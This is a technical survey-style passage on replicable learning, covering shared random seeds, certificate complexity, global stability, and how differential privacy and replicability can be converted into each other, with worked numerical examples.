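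A learner with private coins may return different outputs on two samples even when its output *distributions* are nearly the same. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) studies learners for which the expected total variation distance between these two distributions is at most Δ. To make such a learner replicable, each laboratory computes the output distribution for its own sample and draws from it by correlated sampling with the shared seed. This leaves the output distribution, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, and two runs disagree with probability at most 2Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.05, that is about 9.5%.

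In a small example, each laboratory flips a coin 101 times and adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to its count of heads before taking the majority. A laboratory with 55 heads reports "high" with probability 15/21, and one with 50 heads does so with probability 10/21. If the coin is fair and the laboratories use private random numbers, they agree half the time. If they instead use a shared seed to draw their reports by correlated sampling, they agree about 74% of the time.

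In *Stability is Stable*, the learner for a finite hypothesis class draws an error threshold at random and returns a random hypothesis whose error on the sample is at most that threshold. To coordinate their choices, two laboratories can put all hypotheses in a shared random order and each return the first that passes. If one has a set A of passing hypotheses and the other a set B, they agree with probability |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, because they return the same hypothesis exactly when the first one in either set is in both. The random threshold is unlikely to fall where a small change in the data would let many more hypotheses pass.

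Zhang replaces the threshold with weights. The seed gives every hypothesis a random number from an exponential distribution. Each laboratory divides these numbers by weights based on its own data and returns the hypothesis with the smallest result, so the probability of returning a hypothesis is proportional to its weight. A hypothesis with C errors on the sample has weight (1 − C/B)ᵏ if C is below a limit B, and zero otherwise. The exponent k grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. One more error usually changes a weight only slightly, so both laboratories tend to return the same hypothesis. The limit B excludes inaccurate hypotheses whatever the seed.

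The standard method of correlated sampling works only if there are finitely many possible outputs or the distributions have some special structure. In 2023 it was still not known whether any method works for general infinite spaces. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* that correlated sampling can also take exponential time when the outputs are strings of bits. If the output is a labelling of 30 points, the dartboard has more than a billion columns, and a laboratory needs more than a billion random points on average before one falls below its marks.

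### Why making random bits public never hurts agreement

An algorithm may use some random bits that both laboratories share and others that each laboratory draws privately. Sharing the private bits too never makes agreement less likely, for the same reason that a common seed never does worse than separate ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of each output's average probability over the private bits is at most the average of its squared probability.

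For instance, suppose a learner has two possible outputs and uses one of two equally likely random strings. It gives the first output with probability 0.9 under the first string and 0.2 under the second. Two runs agree with probability 0.82 if both use the first string, 0.68 if both use the second, and 0.26 if they use different strings. Runs that share a string therefore agree with probability 0.75 on average, while runs that draw their strings independently agree with probability only 0.505, because half of those pairs use different strings.

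Making the bits public doesn't change the accuracy of either run, but it can lead both laboratories to make the same mistake. If an unlucky seed usually leads to a wrong output, a second laboratory with that seed will probably get the same wrong output. Agreement between runs with a common seed is therefore weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement between runs with separate seeds. To check for such errors, a laboratory can repeat the analysis with a new seed and see whether the second result is also accurate, even if it isn't identical to the first.

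### Lost seeds and published seeds

Kalavasis and colleagues say the shared string models the random seed that people already set when they run learning software, and they note that it is easy to share. This is a fair answer for new work if the laboratory publishes its seed with its program, but it doesn't help with an old study whose seed nobody recorded.

Without a shared seed, a randomized procedure can replicate less often than a simple deterministic one. Suppose two laboratories use the eight cutoffs from the start of this section with separate seeds, and the coin has a bias of 0.45. Two of the eight cutoffs are below 0.45, so each laboratory reports "high" about a quarter of the time, and they agree about 62.5% of the time. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, they would agree more than 99.9% of the time on this coin. The loss is greater for random grids, because two different offsets almost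 never give the same midpoint.

A reader can sometimes recover enough of the seed from a published result to repeat the analysis. For example, a reader who sees the estimate 0.513 and knows that the cells are about 0.185 wide can work out that there are boundaries near 0.420 and 0.606, and so reconstruct the whole grid. This doesn't work for estimates from the shorter cells at the two ends of the range. If the result is just "high" or "low", the reader can infer little about which of eight cutoffs produced it.

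A published seed works as intended if somebody drew it at random and the data source does not depend on it. The guarantee is an average over seeds, so a particular seed may be bad for a particular source. If the failure rate is 1%, at most a tenth of all seeds can make two runs on a given source disagree 10% of the time or more. Many studies can use the same seed without raising the expected share of failures, but if they all estimate averages close to the same value, they will tend to succeed or fail together.

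The replication guarantee fails if someone chooses the data source after seeing the seed. With the grid above, that person can pick a population whose true average is 0.606, and two laboratories will then disagree about half the time. Replication is still very likely if the true average is more than 0.0074 from every boundary, which is true of about 92% of the range on average over offsets. The estimates will be accurate in either case, because the grid's error bound holds for every offset. An accuracy guarantee that holds only on average over seeds would not ensure this, since the published seed may usually give a wrong answer on the chosen source.

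If the laboratories reuse a seed, the first result may reveal the grid, even if the seed was kept secret until that analysis was over. Someone who then chooses the next population can place its average on a boundary. The laboratories can avoid this by drawing new shared bits for each analysis after its data source is fixed. Each analysis still has its own chance of failure, and these chances add up over a long series. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when each new problem and its data source may depend on earlier answers, replicating all k answers can take on the order of k² times as much data as replicating one.

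## How many shared random bits are needed?

A seed that picks one of eight cutoffs is three bits long. The offset of a random grid is a real number, which would take infinitely many bits to write down exactly. A laboratory has to publish its seed before anyone else can reproduce its result, so Hopkins and Moran compare the seed's length to the amount of communication a task requires. A short seed is also easier to recover. If a laboratory loses a five-bit seed, a reader can run the program on fresh data with each of the 32 possible seeds and see whether one gives the published result.

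Dixon and colleagues call the seed a certificate. They took the idea from randomized algorithms with few "influential" bits, whose output depends almost entirely on a short random string. In their definition, all but a fraction δ of the seeds must each have one accurate output that appears with probability at least 1 − δ. Hopkins and Moran replace δ with a fixed target, replication with probability above one half, so that each task has a single number. This number, the task's certificate complexity, is the fewest shared random bits with which algorithms can solve the task at every confidence level and meet that target.

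### One short seed for twenty coins

To estimate the biases of d coins to within ε, Dixon and colleagues use an ℓ-bit seed to shift a grid.

1. Estimate each bias to within ε₀ = ε/(2^ℓ + 1).
2. Mark every multiple of 2ε₀ on the line, and keep only every 2^ℓ-th mark. The seed determines which mark to start from.
3. Round each estimate to the nearest mark that is left.

Rounding moves an estimate by at most 2^ℓ·ε₀, so the total error is at most ε. The points where the rounded value changes are at least 2ε₀ apart for different seeds. A coin's bias can therefore be within ε₀ of such a point for at most one seed, and with 20 coins this can happen for at most 20 seeds.

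With eight bits there are 256 seeds, so at most 7.8% are bad. If ε is 0.05, about 110 million flips of each coin make all 20 estimates accurate enough 99% of the time, and two runs disagree less than 10% of the time. In general, log(d/δ) bits, rounded up, keep the share of bad seeds below δ. (Logarithms of bit counts are to base 2.)

All the coins use the same shift. Separate shifts would take 160 bits instead of eight and wouldn't improve this bound, because the chance that some coin is borderline is at most the sum of the chances for each coin, whether or not the shifts are independent.

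Five shared random bits are enough for two runs to agree on all 20 coins with probability above one half. For a given coin, at most one of the 32 seeds is bad. Even with that seed, the estimate rounds to one of two values, so two runs agree at least half the time. The probability that they disagree is then at most 1/64 for this coin and at most 20/64, or 31%, for any of the 20 coins, plus the small chance of an inaccurate estimate. Four bits are not enough, by a theorem that applies to every statistical task.

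### From few bits to global stability

Hopkins and Moran prove that if η is the best level of global stability for a task, its certificate complexity C satisfies

log(1/η) ≤ C ≤ log(1/η) + 1.

They also prove that about log(1/η) + log(1/ρ) shared random bits are enough for failure rate ρ. Here η is 1/L, where L is the list replicability number, so the first term equals log L.

For the lower bound, suppose two runs that share a three-bit seed agree at least 60% of the time on every distribution.

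1. On any given distribution, at least one of the eight seeds does as well as the average. With this seed two runs agree with probability at least 0.6, so some output h has probability at least 0.6.
2. Run the algorithm on 101 fresh batches with the same seed throughout, and return the most common result. With the good seed, this gives h about 98% of the time, and more batches bring the figure as close to 100% as desired.
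3. Let the laboratory draw the seed privately. It draws the good seed with probability 1/8, so it returns h with probability close to 1/8 or higher.

The new algorithm shares nothing between runs and has a heavy hitter at a level near 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits. The laboratory doesn't need to know which seed is good, and the good seed may differ between distributions.

Two laboratories that guess separately both draw the good seed with probability only 1/64, so this algorithm may still have a low chance of collision. The earlier conversion from heavy hitters to collisions raises this chance to nearly 1/8 or higher and removes the private coins. In general, η is at least 2^−ℓ, so ℓ is at least log(1/η).

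For 20 coins, η is 1/21. A four-bit seed would imply a level of 1/16, which is impossible because it exceeds η, so the certificate complexity is exactly five bits. The lower bound also holds for algorithms that use private random bits as well as the shared seed.

### From global stability to few bits

For the other direction, Hopkins and Moran start from an algorithm with a heavy hitter and use the seed to choose a threshold. They run the algorithm on many batches and estimate how often each output appears. Then they check the outputs in an order fixed in advance and return the first one whose estimated frequency reaches the threshold.

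They illustrate this with four heavy hitters and seven thresholds. Suppose η is 1/4 and the algorithm returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.215 on some distribution. About 1.2 million batches are enough to measure all four probabilities to within 0.0017 with probability 99%. The fixed order is D, C, B, A.

| Threshold | Sure to pass | Borderline | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
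| 0.245 | A | none | A |
| 0.240 | A | B | A or B |
| 0.235 | A, B | none | B |
| 0.230 | A, B | C | B or C |
| 0.225 | A, B, C | none | C |
| 0.220 | A, B, C | none | C |
| 0.215 | A, B, C | D | C or D |

Four of the seven thresholds have no borderline output. If the seed picks one of these, both laboratories return the same result, so they replicate with probability at least about 4/7, or 57%. The laboratories don't know the output probabilities in advance, but this bound holds whatever they are. The most frequent output passes every threshold, since the thresholds all lie slightly below η. At most three other outputs can be frequent enough to matter, and each can be borderline at only one threshold, so at least four thresholds always have no borderline output.

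For a general L, at most L − 1 of the T thresholds are bad, so the failure rate is at most (L − 1)/T, plus the small chance of a poor estimate. With 2L − 1 thresholds, the failure rate is below one half, and choosing a threshold takes log(2L − 1) shared bits, which is less than log L + 1. For failure rate ρ, about (L − 1)/ρ thresholds are enough. The results are accurate because any output that can pass a threshold appears more often than the original algorithm errs.

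This count is too pessimistic because it treats a bad threshold as certain disagreement. At 0.240 both laboratories return either A or B, so they agree at least half the time. The overall probability of agreement in the table is therefore at least 4/7 + 3/14, or about 79%. If m outputs are borderline at the same threshold, there are at most m + 1 possible results, and two runs disagree with probability at most m/(m + 1), which is at most m/2. The failure rate is therefore at most (L − 1)/(2T), so L thresholds are enough for two runs to agree more than half the time.

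By the lower bound, fewer than L equally likely seeds are not enough. The smallest sufficient number of seeds is therefore L, the list replicability number, and the certificate complexity is log L rounded up to a whole number.

| Task | L | Bits to beat one half | Bits that suffice for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| All labellings of 10 points | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| 20 coins | 21 | 5 | 10 |
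| 1,024 diagnostic rules with every combination of verdicts | 513 | 10 | 15 |

Six bits are also necessary in all four rows for a reliable algorithm with a 1% failure rate, because such an algorithm needs about 50 seeds, as the coin cutoffs do.

Using so few bits requires more data, but Hopkins and Moran show that passing the one-half limit multiplies the sample size by at most a polynomial in 1/η. Lower failure rates require still more data, because more thresholds have to fit into the same narrow range below η and the frequency estimates must be precise enough to distinguish them.

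### When no fixed number of bits is enough

A task whose best level of global stability is zero has infinite certificate complexity. It may still be replicable if the laboratories share a random string that is infinite, or one that grows as the allowed chance of error shrinks. For halfspaces with a margin of 0.1, whose list number equals the dimension, the string must have at least 14 bits in 10,000 dimensions. In infinitely many dimensions, no fixed length is enough, although the task is still replicable.

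Even a tiny positive level of global stability, unlike a level of zero, makes replication possible when laboratories share a random seed. Suppose two runs of the best algorithm for a task agree only once in a million attempts. The algorithm is useless for replication without a seed, but with a shared seed of 26 bits and enough data, laboratories can replicate each other's results 99% of the time.

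### Random bits in private algorithms

Differentially private algorithms also need random bits, but they have to keep at least some of them secret. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one person's data and any set O of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. A deterministic algorithm can be differentially private with δ below 1 only if changing one person's data never changes its output. Changing one person's data at a time can turn any data set into any other of the same size, so such an algorithm must give the same output for all data sets of a given size.

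Generating enough random bits can be a practical problem. Canonne, Su and Vadhan (2025), in *The Randomness Complexity of Differential Privacy*, cite an estimate that the private release of the 2020 US census needed at least 90 terabytes of random bits. They began the study of how few bits a private algorithm can use, with the task of answering d counting queries, such as how many people have each of d characteristics. Ghentiyala (2025), in *Efficient derandomization of differentially private counting queries*, looks for computationally efficient ways to use fewer random bits on the same task. *Overcoming the Randomness-Utility Trade-off in Answering Differentially Private Linear Queries* (2026) answers a more general kind of query with an algorithm that uses on the order of log d random bits on average, whereas adding separate noise to each of d answers would take a number of bits proportional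 to d.

Hopkins and Moran connect the number of bits to global stability. Their cleanest result concerns T users who each contribute a whole batch of data, with privacy protecting each user's entire batch. If T is at least about log(1/δ)/(ηε), a private algorithm needs no more than

log(1/η) + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)

random bits, plus smaller terms. With η = 1/4, ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, the three terms add up to about 25 bits. The algorithm works as follows.

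1. Apply a list-replicable algorithm to each user's batch, which gives T proposed outputs. Nearly all of them come from the same short list of correct ones.
2. Add several copies of a fixed dummy output, so that some output is always common enough to choose.
3. Use a standard private selection method to pick an output that appears almost as often as the most common one.
4. Replace the method's random choice with an approximation that uses few bits.

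The last step relies on an observation by Canonne and colleagues. On a given data set, the selection method can return at most T + 1 different outputs, and a short random string is enough to closely approximate a distribution on so few outputs. For example, four random bits have 16 possible values. Assigning 8, 5 and 3 of them to three outputs approximates the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to within 0.0125. The approximation uses only outputs that the selection method could already return, so it can't introduce a new error.

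In the other direction, an algorithm that uses ℓ random bits can return at most 2^ℓ different outputs on any one data set. If the algorithm is private enough, its output distribution on a typical data set is close to its output distribution on fresh data. Hopkins and Moran use this to show that a run on fresh data returns one of those same 2^ℓ outputs with probability at least 0.3. At least one of them therefore has probability at least 0.3/2^ℓ, which makes it a heavy hitter. So log(1/η) is less than ℓ + 2.

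This converse requires ε to be at most a constant times 1/√(T log T) and δ at most a constant times 1/T. The condition on δ is mild, but with 10,000 users, ε has to be below about 0.003 times the constant, so the converse doesn't cover an algorithm with ε = 1. The lower bound of Canonne and colleagues for d totals has a similar restriction. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy* (2026) restates that bound as requiring ε to be at most 1/d and δ at most 1/(6d²).

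Applying a private algorithm for T users to a random selection from a larger group of T/ε users reduces ε, but the selection takes about T log(1/ε) extra bits. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.00001, that is roughly 16,600 bits. Hopkins and Moran ask whether a number of bits proportional to log(T/ε), about 27 here, would be enough. They also leave open exactly which combinations of T, ε and δ the converse covers.

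The randomness of the data can't replace these internal bits, because privacy has to hold for every fixed data set, including one that an attacker has partly chosen or one whose records are not independent. But some of the internal randomness can be public. *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism* splits the internal randomness into a public and a private part and requires the privacy guarantee to hold for every value of the public part.

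### Saving bits and samples together

The shifted grid for d coins uses very few shared bits but about d³/(ε²δ²) flips in total. Chen and colleagues note that replicable algorithms need only about d²/(ε²ρ²) flips, up to logarithmic factors, if seed length doesn't matter. At comparable failure rates, the short seed therefore requires about d times as much data.

The same tension appears when laboratories start from an algorithm whose runs rarely agree. Hopkins and Moran's method works for any probability ν that two runs with a shared seed agree, even one far below one half. For at least a fraction ν/2 of the seeds, some output must then have probability ν/2 or more. The laboratories share enough seeds to include one of these, run the algorithm with all of them, and use a replicable selection procedure to choose among the results. The sample size grows only by a factor of about 1/(ρν)², up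 to logarithms, but the number of shared bits is large. If ν is 1%, the laboratories need hundreds of seeds before the selection starts.

For classification, the known methods that use few examples rely on correlated sampling, and they need more shared random bits as the hypothesis class grows. Hopkins and Moran built a learner to use fewer bits, but the number of examples it needs can be exponential in a polynomial of the Littlestone dimension. They ask whether one learner can use both few examples and few bits, and expect that this will take new ideas.

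Zhang answers the question for one family of classes, all labellings of d points, in the realizable setting. The learner uses the optimal order of samples and a seed of order log d + log log n + log(1/ρ) bits, where n is the sample size. It reduces the sample to a label and a count for each point. Because there are finitely many such summaries, a limited set of seeds can give every pair of them nearly the same chance of disagreement as an unlimited random string would. The learner stores its output for each seed and summary in a table, and the shared seed selects a row.

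For ten points, with a permitted error and a failure rate of 0.1 each, Zhang's formulas give about 12.8 million examples and a 16-bit seed. With unlimited data, a six-bit seed would be enough. But the bound on the size of the table is about 10⁸⁰ bits, which is too many to store.

Zhang also gives a learner for finite classes of VC dimension 1 that saves samples, shared bits and computing time at once. It uses log(2/ρ) shared bits, rounded up, which is eight for a failure rate ρ of 1%. However, it must know in advance how often each point occurs, which leaves only the labels to learn.

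## Which problems can be learned replicably, and what has privacy to do with it?

For classification with error-free data, the answer is exact. Two laboratories with a shared seed can learn a hypothesis class replicably if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The same condition decides whether the class has a positive level of global stability and whether a differentially private algorithm can learn it. (Partial classes, such as halfspaces with a margin, are an exception.)

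Many infinite classes meet this condition. Suppose every product carries two numbers, and a product is genuine if the pair lies on an unknown straight line. A learner can call every pair fake except those it already knows to be genuine. It makes at most two mistakes, because two genuine pairs determine the line. The class therefore has Littlestone dimension 2, although it contains infinitely many lines. More generally, Bun and colleagues note that rules defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree have finite Littlestone dimension, while rules defined by inequalities, such as a cutoff on a blood reading, may not.

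### From few mistakes to a recurring classifier

In the example with the line, suppose each sample contains only one genuine pair, and rarely the same one. One laboratory gets the point p and another gets q, so their classifiers differ. Suppose the second laboratory's run also receives p as an extra example, with a label chosen by a coin flip. If that label is "genuine", the run has two points on the line and returns the correct line. Every run that succeeds this way returns the same classifier, even if the samples are very different.

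Bun and colleagues extend this idea to any class of finite Littlestone dimension d. They start from an online learner that makes at most d mistakes. If it makes d mistakes on correctly labelled data, it must have found the correct classifier, since otherwise an adversary could force one more mistake. If a typical run makes only d − 1 mistakes, they compare two runs:

1. If the two final classifiers are often identical, some classifier already recurs often enough.
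2. If not, choose a point on which they disagree, and pick its label by a coin flip.
3. Give this example to the run whose classifier predicts the other label. This forces its d-th mistake.
4. If the coin gave the true label, the run now has the correct classifier.

When typical runs make fewer mistakes, the algorithm needs a knockout tournament with more rounds. Each contestant in a round won an earlier contest, and the proof counts only the cases in which both contestants' labels so far and the new coin flip are correct. Each round therefore squares and then halves the probability of success, which gives 1/2, 1/8, 1/128 and so on. This is why the level of stability is doubly exponentially small in d.

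When corrected for contestants that agree, the key lemma gives a level of 2 to the power −2^(d+2). For thresholds with eight cutoffs, where d is 3, that is about one in four billion. A learner that returns one of the eight cutoffs has a heavy hitter at level 1/8, so the tournament is useful only for classes that are infinite or extremely large.

### From a recurring classifier to a private one

To make the learner private, Bun and colleagues run it on about 1/η separate batches of data, where η is the stability level, and count how often each classifier appears. Changing one patient's record changes only one batch, so at most one classifier's count falls by one and another's rises by one. A standard private method adds noise to the counts and publishes only the classifiers that recur often. A second private method then uses fresh data to choose an accurate classifier from that list.

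A learner with a shared seed needs far fewer batches because, with a good seed, most batches give the same classifier. That classifier leads the vote by a wide margin, so a little noise is enough to hide any single batch's vote.

### What goes wrong on an infinite line

Rounding to a shared random grid does not solve the problem for thresholds. Suppose two laboratories each estimate the cutoff and round it to such a grid. They must choose the grid's spacing without knowing the population, and all of the population's readings might lie inside a single cell. If each laboratory instead adapts the spacing to its own data, the two must also agree on the spacing, which is another replication problem.

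Alon, Livni and colleagues (2019) proved in *Private PAC Learning Implies Finite Littlestone Dimension* that no private learner can learn a class of infinite Littlestone dimension. By a result from mathematical logic, a class of Littlestone dimension d contains a copy of the thresholds on at least ⌊log₂ d⌋ points. A class of infinite Littlestone dimension therefore contains thresholds on arbitrarily many points, so it is enough to show that no private learner can learn those.

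A learner that uses n examples might treat some readings specially, for example by favouring round numbers. But Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, gives a large set of readings on which the learner effectively uses only their order. On these readings, the probability that it labels a new one "at risk" depends almost entirely on the order of the labels in the sample and on how many sample readings lie below the new one.

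For an accurate learner, this probability is close to 0 for very low readings and close to 1 for very high ones. A new reading has only n + 1 possible positions among the n sample readings, so the probability must change by at least 1/(2n) between at least one pair of neighbouring positions. A single patient's reading separates that pair, and the learner treats new readings just below it differently from those just above it.

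Alon and colleagues use this jump to breach privacy. The idea is easiest to see when δ = 0. Suppose the patient's reading could be any of T values within a gap in the sample. Someone who saw the results of k runs on the same data could find the reading by binary search, checking about log T values. Estimating the probabilities at these values accurately enough requires k to be on the order of n² log log T.

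If each run is ε-private, k runs together are kε-private. Suppose the search finds the patient's place with probability at least 1/2. Because the T data sets differ only in this patient's reading, the verdict "place j" must have probability at least e^(−kε)/2 on all of them, for every j. The search gives only one verdict, so on any one data set these probabilities add up to at most 1, and T is at most 2e^(kε). But k grows only with log log T, so this inequality fails once T is large enough, and on an infinite line T can be arbitrarily large.

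Blondal and colleagues use the same jump in their paper on agnostic learners, without reference to privacy. Suppose a learner almost always returns one of L classifiers. For most samples, the probabilities with which it labels the readings "at risk" are then close to a weighted average of these L classifiers. Up to a small error, the number of such averages is finite and does not depend on the length of the line. But the jump moves with the sample and can be in any of a very large number of places.

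On a long enough line, two samples must therefore have nearly the same average even though some reading lies below the jump in one and above it in the other. This is a contradiction because the two probabilities at that reading differ by at least 1/(2n). The proof works because extra batches can make outputs outside the list much rarer than 1/n. It rules out even a list whose length may grow as the permitted error shrinks.

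A finite line avoids the contradiction, but the number of samples needed for private learning grows very slowly with the line's length. For thresholds on 2^d points, Bun and colleagues cite bounds that depend on d through log* d, the number of times one must apply the base-2 logarithm, starting from d, to reach 1 or less. For 2⁶⁴ points, log* d is 4. Because log* d grows without limit as d increases, no single sample size is enough for all finite lines.

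The resulting equivalence determines which classes are learnable, but it is a poor way to build an algorithm. *Stability is Stable* notes that converting a private learner into a replicable one through the Littlestone dimension may increase the number of examples needed from n to an exponential tower of height n. The paper therefore looks for direct conversions.

### Converting between privacy and replicability

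The direct conversions work for any statistical task, including estimation and hypothesis testing, which have no Littlestone dimension. Differential privacy concerns arbitrary data sets that differ in one record, while replicability concerns random ones that may differ in every record. Perfect generalization connects the two. It means someone who knows the population, but has never seen the sample, could produce nearly the same distribution of outputs.

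Formally, an algorithm A is (β, ε, δ)-perfectly generalizing if for every data distribution D there is a distribution Sim_D such that, with probability at least 1 − β over the sample S, every set O of outputs satisfies

e^(−ε)(Sim_D(O) − δ) ≤ Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Sim_D(O) + δ.

The one-way version requires only the right-hand inequality. An accurate classifier can violate even this inequality, for example by storing its training data in the last decimal places of its parameters, which barely affect its predictions. Perfect generalization rules this out because nobody could reproduce those decimals from the population alone.

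A private algorithm becomes one-way perfectly generalizing if its ε is small enough. Replacing a whole sample of m records amounts to m single-record changes. In the worst case, their effects add up to mε. For random data, the effects largely cancel and the total is about ε√m, so keeping it small requires ε well below 1/√m.

An algorithm that uses n records can reach this level by collecting a larger sample of m records and running on n of them chosen at random. Each person then influences the result only with probability n/m, which lowers ε to about εn/m. A target of ρ requires εn/m to be at most about ρ/√m, so m must be at least about ε²n²/ρ². With n = 1,000, ε = 1 and ρ = 0.1, that is 100 million records, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

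Correlated sampling then turns similar output distributions into identical outputs without changing the algorithm's accuracy. If the algorithm is one-way perfectly generalizing with parameters β, ε and δ, the failure rate is at most 4(β + 2ε + δ). When all three are 0.005, this bound is 8%.

The table gives the costs when the original algorithm uses n records. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

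| Conversion | Records needed | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Replicable to approximately private | n · log(1/δ)/ε | none |
| Replicable to perfectly generalizing | n/ε² | none |
| Approximately private to one-way perfectly generalizing | n² | none |
| One-way perfectly generalizing to replicable | n | finitely many possible outputs; may be slow |

A replicable algorithm can be made private by running it with several random seeds, each on many separate batches of data, and privately selecting one of the most common outputs. Several seeds are necessary because the outputs for a single seed may not agree across batches.

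The second row of the table has a less obvious construction. An algorithm with failure rate ρ is already perfectly generalizing with ε = 0, but its β and δ are only about as small as ρ. Lowering ρ to one in a million would take about a trillion times as much data. *Stability is Stable* avoids this by allowing a positive ε. Its algorithm tries about log(1/δ) seeds, finds the most common output for each, and picks among these outputs at random, strongly favoring those that recur most. Two runs may pick different outputs, but their output distributions are close, which is all that perfect generalization requires.

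Making a private algorithm replicable can require roughly squaring the number of records, and this increase is unavoidable in general. Suppose each record contains one flip of each of d coins, and the task is to estimate all their biases. Without any stability requirement, about log d records are enough. Up to logarithmic factors, private algorithms need about √d records and replicable ones need about d. For 10,000 coins, that is about 100 records for a private algorithm and 10,000 for a replicable one, ignoring those factors.

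The conversions also solve a problem in privacy research. Ghazi and colleagues had asked when an algorithm that protects single records can be turned into one that protects everything a person contributes. *Stability is Stable* shows that this is always possible for tasks with finitely many outputs if each person contributes nearly the square of the number of records the original algorithm used. The new algorithm then needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε people.

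Converting a weakly private learner to a replicable one and back also gives an explicit way to lower δ, the small probability with which the privacy guarantee may fail. Bun and colleagues had proved that a class with a weakly private learner also has one with a far smaller δ, but their proof did not show how to turn one into the other.

### A task that is easy to do privately but hard to replicate

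Three of the four conversions preserve efficiency. The step to replicability may not, because it uses correlated sampling, which can be slow. *Stability is Stable* proves that, under standard assumptions about public-key cryptography, no general method for this step can avoid the slowdown.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a bit with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Each bit has many possible encryptions. The proof uses a scheme in which anyone can also turn an encryption into a fresh random encryption of the same bit without learning the bit. The data are random encryptions of one unknown bit, all made with the same public key, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit.

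A private algorithm can essentially pick one of the encryptions at random and refresh it. The result is a random encryption of the bit and gives no hint of which record the algorithm picked. A replicable algorithm, by contrast, must return the same encryption for almost every sample. If an efficient algorithm could do this, an eavesdropper could use it to break the encryption:

1. Encrypt 0 many times with the public key, run the algorithm on the results with a fixed seed, and write down its output c₀.
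2. Do the same for 1, with the same seed, and write down c₁.
3. Refresh an intercepted encryption many times, and run the algorithm on these copies, again with the same seed.
4. If the output is c₀, the secret bit is 0. If it is c₁, the bit is 1.

The data contain enough information, so the obstacle is computing time. With unlimited time, a laboratory could find the bit by brute force and output its alphabetically first encryption, and this result would replicate every time.

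Such a result requires some cryptographic assumption. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If none existed, correlated sampling would always be efficient, and so would the conversion to replicability. Public-key encryption is a stronger assumption than one-way functions, and the weakest assumption that separates privacy from replicability is unknown.

The efficient conversion from replicability to privacy gives approximate differential privacy, where δ is positive. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* uses its replicable learner to prove an impossibility result about conversions to pure differential privacy, where δ is zero.

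### Where other definitions of stability fit in

*Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* requires that a learner's output distributions on two independent samples be close, on average, in total variation distance. This requirement depends only on the learner's output distribution for each data set, while replicability also depends on how the program uses its random bits.

Suppose one program prints a random bit and ignores its data. Another prints the same random bit, but reverses it if the data contain an odd number of heads. On any data set, both programs print 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both meet the total variation requirement perfectly. With a shared seed, the first always replicates, but the second prints the same bit on two independent sets of fair coin flips only half the time. Correlated sampling would make the second program replicable.

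The paper proves that the total variation requirement and replicability are equivalent whenever the data domain is countable, even with infinitely many possible outputs. For classification, it also proves that both are equivalent to approximate differential privacy, but this proof uses the Littlestone dimension, which leads to the tower-sized sample bounds. *Stability is Stable* needs only about n² records but assumes finitely many outputs.

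"Total variation stability" can refer to two different properties. In an older definition, the two data sets differ in a single record, and almost any learner can satisfy it by using a small random part of its data. Every class of finite VC dimension, including thresholds on an infinite line, is learnable under that definition. The definition in which the two data sets are independent samples is much stronger.

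Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, use the stronger version to ask whether a weaker notion of privacy could make more tasks possible. They consider any numerical measure of privacy that satisfies four conditions:

- Reordering the records or renaming the data values does not reduce privacy.
- A private algorithm cannot reveal almost the whole data set.
- The privacy loss of several analyses together grows more slowly than their number.
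- Using k times as much data can reduce the privacy loss by a factor of about k.

They prove that any algorithm that is private by such a measure can be converted into a differentially private one for the same task, with only polynomially more data. The main step shows that if an algorithm's output distribution changes too much between independent samples, running many copies of it, each with the data values renamed at random, would reveal nearly the whole data set. An algorithm that meets the four conditions must therefore, after some extra data, be stable in total variation, and known conversions then make it differentially private. Requiring privacy only for typical data sets thus cannot make a new task learnable unless the definition drops one of the four conditions.

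*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (Moran, Schefler and Shafer, 2023) sorts many of these definitions into two families. Each definition compares a learner's output distribution with a reference distribution. In the first family, the reference may depend on the data source, as Sim_D does. For classification, approximate differential privacy, replicability, global stability and perfect generalization belong to this family, and a class is learnable under one exactly when it is learnable under the others. In the second family, a single reference distribution must work for every data source. Pure differential privacy belongs to this family, and some classes of finite Littlestone dimension have no purely private learner.

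### When the data contain errors

Moving to agnostic learning does not change which classes can be learned privately, or replicably with a shared seed, but it does change which can be learned with global stability. Chase and colleagues proved in their paper with Chornomaz that the finite classes are exactly those with an agnostic learner whose level of stability stays above a fixed positive number as the permitted excess error α shrinks.

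The impossibility for infinite classes follows from the same theorem about spheres as the lower bound for halfspaces with a margin. If finitely many open sets cover a sphere of dimension n, and none of them contains two opposite points, then some point lies in at least (n + 3)/2 of them. As before, a list μ of signed numbers describes a distribution over finitely many readings, where each number's size gives the probability of a reading and its sign gives the label. An agnostic learner must handle every such list.

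1. The list −μ reverses all the labels, so a classifier with loss 0.45 on μ has loss 0.55 on −μ.

2. Suppose two hypotheses in the class have losses 0.4 and 0.6 on μ. On −μ, their losses are 0.6 and 0.4. An acceptable classifier must have loss at most 0.4 + α in both cases. Its two losses add up to 1, so no classifier is acceptable on both μ and −μ if α is below 0.1. In general, α must be less than half the gap between the two losses.

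3. We therefore need a sphere of distributions on each of which some two hypotheses have different losses. Write each hypothesis as a list of +1s and −1s, and allow only those μ that are combinations of differences between these lists. If all hypotheses had the same loss on such a μ, it would be at right angles to every difference, and so to itself. Only a list of zeros has that property.

4. If r of the differences are independent, the allowed μ form a sphere of dimension r − 1. The largest gap between two losses has a positive minimum on this sphere, so we can choose α below half of that minimum.

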